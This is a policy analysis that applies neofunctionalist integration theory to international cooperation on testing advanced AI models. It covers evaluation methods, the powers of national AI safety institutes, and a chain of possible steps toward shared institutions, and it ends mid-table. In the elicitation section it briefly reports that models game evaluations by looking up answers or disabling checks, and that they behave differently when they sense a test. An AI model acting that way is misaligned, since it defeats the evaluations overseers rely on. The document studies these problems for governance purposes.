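# Whether sector-by-sector cooperation can build shared international institutions for advanced AI safety

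## The question and the terms it uses

Functional cooperation is joint work by states on one practical task without a prior political union or general treaty. Some scholars of international relations have long held that such work tends to spread, a process they call spillover. In their account, officials who manage one task together keep encountering related ones, and in time their governments give a common body more authority. Since 2024 a group of governments has worked together to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Whether that work could grow into shared international institutions for AI safety is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "shared" and "institution" mean.

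In July 2026 ten governments, counting the European Union as one, agreed on how to run one kind of test. They are the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) covers everything from choosing questions to checking records afterwards, including which software settings a tester should write down, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

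Suppose the British and Japanese members both follow the guidance, test the same unreleased model for its ability to break into computer systems, and arrive at the same score. They would still have to settle whether each of them should have had access to the model, whether the score is too high for release, and who could stop a release. The British and US governments handled access between themselves. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had told the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US authorities judged them secure. Britain announced a reversal the next month, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has not settled, even domestically, what level of risk is too high or who can stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business,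 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and another is the lack of a power to halt deployment.

So the July guidance could be a beginning, or it could be all that the ten can agree on. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), likened common definitions to a measuring stick on which each government could pick its own limit according to the risk it accepts. Common definitions would benefit companies and regulators, but the ten could adopt them and still never agree on a limit.

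### Models, developers and tests

An advanced AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Most are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software or, with suitable tools, carry out tasks on a computer. People in the field often call advanced models "frontier" models, and the definition changes as the technology advances. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in Britain in 2023. The declaration refers to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold and tend to base it on the scale of training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A bill before the US Congress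 would cover systems whose training requires more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A developer is a company that trains such models. There are few developers, and companies headquartered in the United States and China build most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes. China is not a member of the Network. Most of the ten members therefore depend on companies under another government's jurisdiction for models to test.

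An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The July guidance covers automated evaluations, in which evaluators give the model a set of questions and a program, often a second language model, grades the answers. The evaluator first writes down the ability to be tested, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and then looks for questions that measure it. Evaluators can't compare leading models using questions that all of them get right. Questions that have leaked into the training data are worse, because a model can score well on them from memory.

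Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. They reword the instructions, adjust the format, or let the model reason for longer, and see whether the score rises. An evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score rises on a particular set of questions learns little beyond how the model handles those questions. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might read five closely to understand how the model answers, use 150 for tuning, and keep the last 45 unseen until the final run. The published score comes only from that run. Members call the failure to separate tuning from testing one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in the field.

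Two competent teams can get different scores from the same model because one of them tried harder or found better instructions. OpenAI acknowledges this in its advice on outside evaluations, which describes capability claims as "only as strong as the elicitation behind them". A low score may show only that nobody found the right way to ask, while a high score shows that the model can do the task, provided the evaluator has ruled out leaks and shortcuts. Models sometimes pass by finding the answers online or by disabling the check they were about to fail. Their behaviour can also change when something in the wording suggests a test, whether or not their visible reasoning mentions this. A government therefore learns little from a foreign partner's score unless it also receives the settings and the full logs.

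The guidance is also limited to the easier part of the subject. It excludes tests of safeguards (the barriers developers build against misuse), of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and of agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps a human do harm. Much of the recent trouble has come from agents. Members intend to give them particular attention next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

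### What an AI safety institute can and cannot do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to test them. Official names vary. Britain's has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Araujo and colleagues examined the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that they were technical organisations with a mandate for the safety of advanced systems but no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is the exception in the Network because it also regulates the European market.

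Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in the institutes' lack of powers, which let them stay small, hire specialists and avoid some political fights. Being part of government probably still helped them, because a company that refused to cooperate risked being compelled to later. This leverage depends on how credible the threat of compulsion is, and governments have been slow to put it into law.

The institutes most need pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the public can use it. The British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will report incidents, or that anything will happen when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the United States,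 an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

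This may change. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to require independent evaluation, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a proposed clause that would let British ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A US bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. All of these were still proposals in November 2026.

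The Australian proposal would create a new regulator, with the country's safety institute supplying expertise. The British committee also wants a separate regulator, with ministers deciding what risk is acceptable and the institute providing evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The American bill relies on an intelligence agency. If these plans went through, the institutes that cooperate internationally would mostly still lack authority over developers at home. Before joint testing could lead to joint authority, cooperation would have to extend within each government from the institute to the body that holds that authority.

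### Three meanings of the shared good

People who call AI safety a shared good mean that it benefits every country and that countries should provide it together. By AI safety, they may mean a common method of measurement, shared information about risk, or restraint by developers. These differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Verification here means checking that another party has done what it promised without relying on its word.

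A common method, such as the July guidance, is the easiest to check. If Canada doubts that Singapore is following the guidance, Canadian staff can read the published report, ask for the logs, and run the same questions on a model that both can use. Neither side gives up much by complying, and both get results they can compare.

Shared information about risk covers test results on dangerous abilities, reports of incidents, and ways to get round a model's safeguards. The members have not agreed even in principle on what evaluators should and should not share. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on the members' talks in San Diego in December 2025, lists this among the unresolved questions. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, but with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would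 withhold such things as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. That is sensible, but it makes checking harder. A recipient that has the model can try to reproduce a result it has received, but it has no comparable way to find a result that the sender withheld, and it cannot easily tell whether the sender had a legitimate reason for withholding it.

Restraint means that a developer delays a model, limits who may use it, or does not train it at all. Outsiders can see a public release but not training or internal use, and the Commons committee counts weak controls on both of these among its ten gaps. To verify restraint, an inspector would have to establish that something did not happen inside data centres whose owners have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away. Restraint also disadvantages the developer that practises it, while rivals share in the benefit. Developers told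 the British committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

A common method for measuring models is easier to agree on than restraint, and it could help governments agree on restraint too. A promise not to release any model above a certain score means little until everyone measures the score in the same way, so an agreement on restraint would probably need a common method. But governments have other uses for a common method. The Network presents its guidance as support for "trusted adoption" of AI by businesses and governments, and a government that wants no limits on developers could sign up to that without changing its position. Agreement on method is therefore weak evidence that agreement on restraint will follow.

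### A scale for institutions

"Institution" is as loose a term as "shared good". It can cover anything from a yearly meeting of officials to a world regulator with its own inspectors. The scale below has five steps, ordered by how much control a member gives up.

| Step | What the members have | What each member gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Officials meet on a schedule and compare notes | Staff time |
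| Common standards | Written methods or rules, which each member applies for itself | Some freedom to do the task its own way |
| Secretariat | Permanent staff who work for the body and for no single member | Money, and some control of the agenda |
| Inspection rights | The body, or other members, may examine models, records or sites | Secrecy |
| Binding decisions | Decisions that oblige even the members that disagree | The last word |

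In this report, a common institution is a standing international body with its own staff and mandate. A body meets this definition once it has a secretariat, and it becomes supranational only when it can make binding decisions. The Network has regular meetings and, since July 2026, a first common standard, which is voluntary and covers one family of tests. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the think tank IAPS, raised the question of a secretariat before the members had first met. Two years later, a member government, Britain, coordinates the Network. The Network has no inspection rights of its own, because pre-release access to models comes from arrangements between individual governments and companies.

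Governments need not take the steps in order. They could in principle grant inspection rights by treaty without first spending years on common standards. A high step also does not guarantee much effect. The depth of cooperation, meaning how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise have done, can be slight in a body with a large secretariat and considerable in a group that only writes standards. The scale describes what governments owe one another, but it is companies that train AI systems. Even a binding decision would reach a developer only through some government's law, and most members of the Network do not yet have such a law.

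## How cooperation on one task is supposed to spread

The idea that one technical task can lead governments towards a common authority goes back to David Mitrany's pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, published it in 1943, while the Allies were debating what should replace the League of Nations. Some reformers wanted a stronger league and others wanted a federation. Mitrany thought both groups had started with how much sovereignty each state would give up, the question on which states were least likely to agree.

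Mitrany wanted cooperation to start with practical needs that crossed borders. The countries concerned would set up an agency to meet each need, and the job would determine the agency's members and powers, which is what letting form follow function meant in practice. Railways might need an agency for each continent, shipping a wider one, and aviation or broadcasting a global one. Governments would hand over only the authority each job required, without having to renounce sovereignty in principle, and these small transfers would add up over the years. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) declined to offer a theory ("I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety") and complained that reformers would sooner fight over one than work together on a problem.

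*Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) sets out the steps in Mitrany's theory. Experts cooperate across borders to solve common problems, and the people who benefit transfer some of their loyalty to the new international agencies. That makes the next round of cooperation easier. Eventually people expect more from these agencies, taken together, than from their national governments, and a world political community takes over. The transfer of loyalty is the weak step. Anyone who posts a letter abroad benefits from the Universal Postal Union, but hardly anyone feels loyal to it. Mitrany also had to assume that politicians would leave the experts alone.

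### From experts to interest groups

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's gradual method but did not expect politicians to stand aside. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany created a common market for the two products. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre, whose institutions have or demand authority over the existing states. He assumed that industrialists, trade unionists, party leaders and officials would make this shift because they expected to gain from it. Scholars call this revised theory neofunctionalism.

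Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community that the same six countries launched in 1958, was more cautious. In *The Political Dynamics of European Economic Integration* (1963), he dropped both the shift of loyalty and the idea of a final destination. He required only that governments stop deciding certain matters alone and that political actors begin to look to the new centre. By this standard, a German steelmaker sending lobbyists to the Community's headquarters is a sign of success, because he has moved his expectations and activities there, whatever he feels about Germany.

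Both men wrote mainly about elites. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out in *Neofunctionalism* that neither gave public opinion much importance, because both assumed that a mildly favourable public would let the elites proceed.

Haas's encyclopedia article *International Integration*, from the mid-1960s, describes how cooperation can spread without governments sharing a vision. Each participant tries to get the most out of the first common task. Their demands only have to be compatible, and central authority may grow without any of them having intended it. Once they notice this, they may like the result and ask for more, or they may conclude the first step was a mistake. Haas saw little reason to think the negative reaction less likely, and he called the tendencies behind spillover extremely fragile. In 1958, he had considered the process more or less automatic.

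### Three ways of spreading

Later writers sorted the process into functional, political and cultivated spillover. Haas and Lindberg had described all three without using those names.

Functional spillover happens because tasks depend on one another. Governments integrate one activity to reach a goal, then find that it relies on a second activity that each country still runs separately, and that problems there keep them from the goal. They can accept the shortfall or bring the second activity under common rules, which may expose a further dependence. For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly under six separate transport policies because raw materials have to move smoothly across borders.

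The number of possible links between tasks grows faster than the number of tasks. With *n* tasks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four tasks give six possible links and eight give twenty-eight. Niemann and Schmitter, who take these figures from the political scientist Paul Pierson, infer that the potential for spillover rises as integration proceeds. But a possible link leads to spillover only if somebody finds it important and persuades the people who decide.

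The end of passport checks between members of the European Community shows how much the spread of cooperation depends on persuasion. A government that stops checking people at an internal border relies on its neighbours' checks at the outer one. It therefore has a reason to want common rules on visas and asylum, since people refused asylum in one country could apply in the next. Governments accepted this reasoning and extended cooperation to visas, asylum, immigration and policing. But the old borders had always been porous, and some scholars think removing the checks changed less than people supposed. On that view, the governments had persuaded themselves that they depended on each other more than they did.

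Political spillover works through organised groups. When a decision that matters to an industry moves to a new body, firms and unions start lobbying that body. They form associations with their counterparts abroad, learn how the new body works, and ask it for things their own governments can't deliver. According to Haas's article, coal and steel producers, dealers and unions wanted closely related sectors brought under the common rules, and they built new associations across borders while their ties to old allies at home weakened.

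Lindberg expected a similar change among officials as they came to treat disagreements as problems to solve together and less often simply defended a national position. He thought this would happen because the European Economic Community's working groups and committees brought thousands of national civil servants into regular contact with one another and with the Community's staff. Niemann and Schmitter cite later studies that give his view some support. The studies found that officials in such committees develop a team spirit and a willingness to revise their positions, though national institutions often still influence them more. The effect takes time, and it weakens when members distrust one another, when a subject becomes politically contentious, or when negotiators lack the expertise to follow a technical argument.

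Cultivated spillover is driven by the common body's own staff, who want to extend its role. Haas distinguished three styles of bargaining. Governments negotiating alone tend to settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept. With a mediator, they may split the difference. A mediator with some independence and a wide enough remit can also find a larger deal in which everyone concedes something and gains something else, which Haas called upgrading the common interest. Suppose one government wants cheaper coal and another wants money to retrain miners. If they discuss only the price of coal, one side's gain is the other's loss. A secretariat that deals with both subjects can combine them in one deal, and it will probably have more to administer afterwards. In the Coal and Steel Community, the mediator was its executive, the High Authority, which Haas credited with helping governments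 reach agreements that extended integration.

Functional pressure can build up between governments that have no common staff, but cultivated spillover requires a secretariat that can at least make proposals. The mechanisms that rely on people organising have the weakest record. Schmitter concedes that interest groups found it harder to combine across borders than he and others had expected, and that the European Commission, the executive of the later Communities, was only occasionally activist. Its role depended a good deal on who its president was and which large countries supported him. Neofunctionalists also overlooked the European Court of Justice, which did much to create supranational authority by establishing that Community law overrides national law.

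### When it should happen

Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, asked whether integration techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could also work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. He looked for an answer in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization (ILO), where employers and unions have seats alongside governments. That arrangement should have favoured political spillover. Haas found that the ILO had developed a meaningful body of labour law but had not risen above the politics of its member governments. Ruggie and colleagues (2008), in their introduction to a reissue of the book, explain that employers, unions and governments had too few aims in common, so the organisation's leaders could build agreement only around neutral technical services. The evidence is thin because it comes from one rather unusual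 body. Haas had planned to compare the ILO with the Food and Agriculture Organization, but he left Geneva early because his son was ill.

Haas's list of conditions begins with the task, which he argued in the encyclopedia article should be specific, closely related to economic welfare, and impossible to complete with the powers first granted. Removing import quotas by fixed percentages on fixed dates is a suitably specific task. Standardizing road signs is specific too, but nobody's livelihood depends on it and it doesn't lead to further cooperation. When he wrote, cooperation on common markets had spread more readily than cooperation on defence, and cultural programmes and human rights had produced little integration.

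He also set conditions for the participants. Their elites should expect compatible rewards, even if they want them for different reasons, and be open to compromise and new members. Countries of very different power or wealth rarely make good partners. Lindberg added that the member states must want to proceed, which sounds almost circular.

Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, revised the list around 1970 after comparing common markets in Europe and in poorer regions. He separated conditions that an observer can measure from those that depend on the participants' perceptions. The measurable ones were economic equality among the members, elites with similar outlooks, interest groups free to organise, and governments able to respond to demands. The participants also had to believe that the benefits were fairly shared, that the outside world gave them good reason to cooperate, and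 that the burdens were light or could be shifted to others. Nye's list helps explain why a scheme can stall even when every member gains from it, since a member that gains less than its neighbour may feel cheated.

Schmitter argued that dissatisfaction, within limits, drives the process. Members who are content with their returns have no reason to reconsider the arrangement. Mildly discontented members look for a remedy, which may be a wider task or a stronger central body, while severely discontented members leave. He suspected that change has a similar limit, with more trade and contact helping until people feel overwhelmed and become defensive.

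Schmitter also listed the conditions that made Western Europe unusually favourable to integration. All the members were democracies, their citizens could organise freely, and the gains from integration went to different countries at different times. NATO, a separate organisation, handled their external security. Early neofunctionalists had treated these conditions as background and saw their importance only after applying the theory to Latin America and finding little integration there.

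Governments that foresee spillover can refuse the first step. In 1996 and 1997, members of the European Union discussed whether to give it authority over external trade in services. Several saw the advantages, but according to Niemann and Schmitter, some of them feared that the Commission would use the new power to open up services inside the Union, which helped persuade them to refuse. Spillover therefore needs governments that do not foresee the later steps, or that value the first step enough to accept the risk. Niemann and Schmitter think governments usually do value it enough, because politicians worry more about success at home in the next few years than about sovereignty in the long run.

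### The other outcomes

Schmitter divided integration into scope and level, which can change independently. Scope is the range of subjects that members handle together, and level is the authority they give to the common body. Full spillover raises both. Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism* charts the alternatives to full spillover that Schmitter set out in 1971.

| Outcome | Scope | Level | What happens |
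|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Higher | The common body takes on new tasks and gains authority |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | Specialised bodies multiply, all under the control of governments |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Higher | An existing body gains authority over its existing task |
| Retrenchment | Narrower | Higher | Members decide more things jointly, on fewer subjects |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Lower | Officials discuss more and decide less |
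| Spill-back | Narrower | Lower | Members withdraw from earlier commitments |
| Encapsulation | Much the same | Much the same | The body does its job, with marginal adjustments |

Spill-around is easy to mistake for progress. Governments can spend ten years setting up a new body for each uncontroversial subject and holding many meetings without creating any more shared authority. Build-up is harder because members have to trust the body they are strengthening. They are more likely to trust it if it already has a record of competent work.

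Schmitter sees encapsulation as the normal result when countries cooperate voluntarily on a common problem. In his account, the members reach a tolerable division of the benefits, and users grow used to the service and don't want to risk it for an uncertain improvement. A small group of officials get to know one another well and become attached to their procedures, and outsiders adapt. The organisation may go on doing useful work for decades, but it leaves its members as sovereign as they were. Schmitter counts hundreds of such bodies, perhaps thousands. A companion entry to Haas's encyclopedia article gives the Universal Postal Union and the ILO as examples of technical bodies whose specialised work rarely spreads into more controversial matters.

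Schmitter expects a different pattern among the few that get past this stage. In his model, integration proceeds through a series of crises, and in each one governments reconsider what they have agreed. If they resolve the early crises by strengthening the common body, regional rules, associations and officials begin to influence what governments want, and spillover becomes the most likely response to the next crisis. He counted as many as five such rounds in Europe by 2002. He also admitted that the model is a very poor predictor of how integration begins and of what follows from the first decisions, which seriously limits its use for judging a young organisation. Since Europe is nearly the only case to have got that far, it is also hard to know how much of the later pattern is general.

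### Governments that refuse, and governments that bargain

Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard made the best-known early objection in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). He argued that governments will pool authority over economic and technical matters, where everyone can gain and losses are tolerable, but not over security, foreign policy and national standing. Success with customs duties does not lead to cooperation in these areas, because a government that misjudges its security may not get a second chance. Countries also differ in their histories and positions in the world, so outside events that should unite them may divide them. Hoffmann could point to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, who kept his ministers away from the Community's council from mid-1965 until early 1966. The council could do little without them.

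Haas replied that nobody could draw a clean line between the two kinds of subject, and he predicted that cooperation in Europe would spread from one to the other. Later neofunctionalists added that the French boycott delayed the Community but did not prevent its long-term growth. Neofunctionalists did concede part of the argument about security. Haas accepted that cooperation on defence spreads less readily than cooperation on trade, and Schmitter wrote that most organisations would become encapsulated long before they reached such sensitive subjects.

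Haas notes that NATO's founders had not planned its integrated military commands in 1948, and that the commands emerged in response to weakness during the Korean War. Governments can evidently share authority over defence when they are frightened enough. But fear, rather than the coal and steel market, led them to do so, so the episode supports Hoffmann's distinction more than Haas's mechanism.

Haas's own forecasts were the most damaging evidence against him. In 1958 he expected a European political community before the end of the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transitional period. In the encyclopedia article he still thought that the six might achieve economic and, in practice, political union over all matters of economic and social welfare by the end of the 1960s, but they did not. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975) Haas gave up on the approach, and he went on to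 argue that scholars should study interdependence in the wider world instead of the internal development of regions. Economically minded critics also argued that integration stagnated in the 1970s because spillover depended on growth, and governments became defensive once growth slowed.

The single-market programme of the mid-1980s revived both European integration and neofunctionalist theory. According to Niemann and Schmitter, Haas judged the neofunctionalist tradition "no longer obsolescent" in a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe* in 2004. This was only a partial retraction, because he was referring to revised versions that had abandoned automatic spillover and drew on newer work on institutions and ideas. Critics have complained that theorists adjust these versions to fit each new event, so the theory rules out very little. Schmitter's own answer to whether spillover will occur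 is "it depends!", but he specifies the conditions it depends on.

Andrew Moravcsik offered a complete alternative in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), which examines the major European bargains from the mid-1950s to the Maastricht Treaty. He divided each bargain into three stages. Governments first form their preferences, mainly in response to the economic interests of domestic producers. They then negotiate, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Finally, they delegate authority to a common body when they want to make their promises to one another credible. On this account, the Commission contributed little to most of the big decisions because governments had the information and skill to strike the deals themselves, and common institutions grow only while the preferences of powerful governments converge.

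Neofunctionalists reply that Moravcsik starts his analysis too late. E-International Relations' *Explaining European Integration* argues that his account leaves out the possibility that earlier integration has already changed the interests governments bring to negotiations. A manufacturer that has sold across a common market for fifteen years will press its government for different things than it did before, and the government will sincerely present the resulting position as a national preference. Schmitter even says that the two theories would be almost indistinguishable if Moravcsik acknowledged the influence of firms and associations organised across borders.

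That overstates the agreement, since they would still differ over the secretariat. But the choice of evidence explains part of the dispute. Someone who studies treaty negotiations will mostly see governments, while someone who studies the years between them will see committees, lobbyists and court cases. Moravcsik has the simpler explanation of the big bargains, but he has less to say about why the issues under negotiation in 1985 were so different from those of 1955.

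### Voters and unfinished institutions

Haas and Moravcsik both described integration as the work of organised interests and governments. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), argued that this was a fair description of the first few decades but no longer held. Since about 1990, European questions had entered elections and referendums, where people's sense of national identity mattered as much as their economic interest. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005. Party leaders who wanted further integration now had to consider whether voters would oppose it. In this account, governments may face real functional pressure to integrate and agree about it, yet still hold back because they expect to lose a vote.

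Neofunctionalists had anticipated the controversy but misjudged its effect. Haas believed that a subject needed to stay out of political argument in order to spill over. Schmitter thought that controversy would draw in a wider public and eventually help integration. He later acknowledged that it arrived much later than it should have and then did integration more harm than good. However, he also observed that when controversy threatens their hold on office, governments still prefer expanding common tasks to cutting them, and they divide the new powers among several institutions. If so, public opposition may change the form of integration more than its extent, since politicians rarely lose elections over an obscure technical agency.

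Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier tried to combine the older theories in *Failing Forward?* (2016), a paper on the euro crisis. In their account, governments bargain as Moravcsik describes, and because the least willing of them must agree, they create an incomplete institution. The gaps later cause a crisis, which is a form of functional spillover. Under pressure, governments negotiate again, and again accept the least that will get them through. European governments introduced a common currency in 1999 without common bank supervision or a rescue fund. After the debt crisis broke out in 2010, they established a permanent rescue fund and gave the European Central Bank authority over the largest banks, but they left out common deposit insurance.

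This explains how integration can advance through decisions that almost everyone considers inadequate, which had puzzled both camps. Jones and his colleagues also recognised a danger in this process. Citizens who see an institution always in crisis may support it less and less, until the next failure leads to retreat. The account is weakest at explaining when that happens. A crisis makes members reconsider, but whether they repair an institution or abandon it depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Members of a currency union would lose a great deal, but members of a body that mostly holds meetings would lose little, and "failing forward" gives no reason to expect them to stay.

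### What would tell the accounts apart

A new common institution is very weak evidence for any one of these writers' accounts over the others, because all of these writers can explain it. The order of events and the record of who asked for what are better evidence.

| Account | What would favour it over its rivals |
|---|---|
| Haas and Lindberg | Trouble with the first task comes before the extension, and groups or common staff demand the extension before governments want it |
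| Hoffmann | Cooperation keeps growing on welfare and stops at security, even where the two are closely connected |
| Moravcsik | Governments' positions match the interests of their own producers, and the outcome would have been the same without the secretariat |
| Hooghe and Marks | Under similar practical pressure, governments extend cooperation on obscure subjects and refuse on those that voters notice |
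| Jones, Kelemen and Meunier | Governments knowingly leave a gap, the gap causes a crisis, and the repair fills only part of it |

The single market shows how hard the test can be to apply. Large European companies lobbied for it through a cross-border organisation they had formed, the European Round Table of Industrialists, and the Commission promoted it with favourable estimates of growth. Niemann and Schmitter treat this as political spillover under nearly ideal conditions, since firms could easily see that one set of rules was better than twelve. Moravcsik could answer that British, French and German leaders had come to want a larger market for reasons of their own, and that the companies and the Commission were promoting a policy these leaders already favoured. To decide between the two explanations, a historian would need to find out when each government changed its position and whether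 the lobbying came first. Even that might not settle the question, because a company that lobbies in Brussels is usually lobbying its own government as well.

Schmitter names two findings that would count against any functionalist explanation. One is a common body whose role expands without tension having built up first. The other is a common body that runs into the expected difficulties, such as quarrels over who benefits or tasks that turn out to be inseparable, but whose members neither compensate for them nor look for another way of working. A body that stays small because its task causes no trouble would not count against his theory, since he expects such encapsulation in most cases.

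## The argument carried over to AI testing

Haas and Lindberg developed their theory by studying cooperation on coal, steel and customs duties, and no published study appears to apply it by name to the joint testing of AI models. Heidebrecht (2025) comes closest in *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration*, which uses neofunctionalism to explain how the European Commission gained power over digital policy. Heidebrecht compared the EU's rules for online platforms with the digital spending in its pandemic recovery fund. The Commission gained authority in both, but spillover was easier to see in the platform rules. Because platforms operate across borders, the Commission could build on the powers it already had in running the single market.

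In *From Pretoria to Brussels*, Sabbaghian and Singh use "spillover" in AI governance to mean the movement of ideas, such as South Africa's "Fair AI" framework, into European debates. This can happen without any transfer of authority.

The case for spillover from AI testing is therefore an inference from two literatures, one on European integration and the other on institutions for AI. The Network has no body like the European Commission, which weakens the case.

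### A chain of six links

In the most favourable version of the argument, cooperation proceeds in six steps: a common test method, comparable results, agreed thresholds, guaranteed access to models, incident reporting, and a body that rules on disputes. After each step, some parties still have a problem that the next step would solve, but others would rather go no further.

The Network already has part of a common method. Governments have reason to develop it further, because institutes that test alone repeat each other's work and can't explain why their scores differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a method could become a standard if the institutes agree on the best steps for testing an ability and their governments write those steps into domestic regulation. (The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and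 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Governments that want guidance only to encourage businesses to adopt AI would gain by stopping before the method becomes a standard.

Dividing the work among institutes would create the pressure for comparable results. Belfield thinks the institutes may specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another testing how far models help people with biological tasks. If Japan stopped running its own biological tests because Britain ran them, it would need the British results, with settings and logs, in a form it could rely on. This is the kind of dependence Haas looked for. But a detailed log of a dangerous test may help an attacker and may reveal a developer's secrets. Security agencies and developers would therefore both have reasons to limit their cooperation to a common method.

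Once the scores are comparable, a developer whose model is allowed in one country and held back in another can see that the difference comes from the two governments' decisions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments planned to identify levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and to prepare proposals for the next summit, in France. The Network's July guidance still leaves out thresholds, which suits governments that hope to attract developers with looser limits and developers that prefer their own thresholds.

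Differences between national laws also make it harder to set a common threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some jurisdictions ban certain uses or abilities outright while others permit them subject to conditions, and that an agreement drafted for one kind of law fits badly into the other. France, Germany and Singapore use only outright bans. The twenty jurisdictions also differ on who must carry out an evaluation and whether a bad result has consequences. A common threshold would change little in a country where failing the test has no legal consequence.

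A threshold for unreleased models is also useless to a government that can't test them before release, so agreement on one would create pressure for guaranteed access, especially in countries without leading developers. Belfield argues that developers would benefit too, because they don't want to give each institute a different form of access or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. That is true of a developer that has to satisfy ten governments, but this step is probably the weakest in the chain. A developer that has to satisfy only its own government already has a single test, and guaranteed access would bring it nine more testers. Its government would also lose the power to decide who sees a model first, which is an advantage even over allies.

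The case for sharing incident reports is stronger. Tests before release miss some failures, and others appear only when people connect a model to new tools. An institute that learns of a failure abroad can add it to its own tests, and repeated incidents with models that passed would show that a threshold was too loose. Few governments are ready for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* adds that reporting duties differ in whether they specify who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Two countries with different triggers would count different numbers of incidents from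 the same failures. The developer responsible for a failure also benefits from not reporting it, and its government may have a legitimate reason to allow this if nobody has fixed the weakness yet.

By the last link, a failed test could close a market. A company that passed in one country and failed in another would want someone to decide which result stands. Without an arbiter, such disputes would go to ministers, and the larger country would usually win. Smaller members would therefore gain from a body that rules on disputes, while larger ones would be better off without it. Moravcsik's point about credible promises gives a large member one reason to agree anyway. A US promise to judge foreign and American models alike would be more credible if an outsider could rule on whether the US had kept it.

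If each of the five links after a common method had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance once the previous one was in place, the chance of completing the chain would be only about one in three (0.8⁵). Neofunctionalists would expect the odds to improve as the common body grows stronger, but the later links also require members to give up more. Governments can also skip links. For example, two countries could share incident reports without agreeing on any threshold.

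The early links appeal to people well outside the Network. The World Internet Conference's contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French researchers, though they do not speak for their countries. They recommend comparable evaluations first, then joint checks on safety commitments, then incident reporting with a joint response. They also want cooperation on agents, on models anyone can download, and on helping more countries run tests. Their five priorities do not include a body that rules on disputes.

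### Seven things to look for

Neofunctionalists' conditions for spillover are loose enough to fit many outcomes in hindsight. For AI testing, they can be turned into seven conditions that an observer could check as events unfold.

| Condition | Sign that it holds | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks depend on each other | Institutes can't finish a test without a partner's data or access, and ask for it | Each institute finishes its own tests and merely notes its partners' results |
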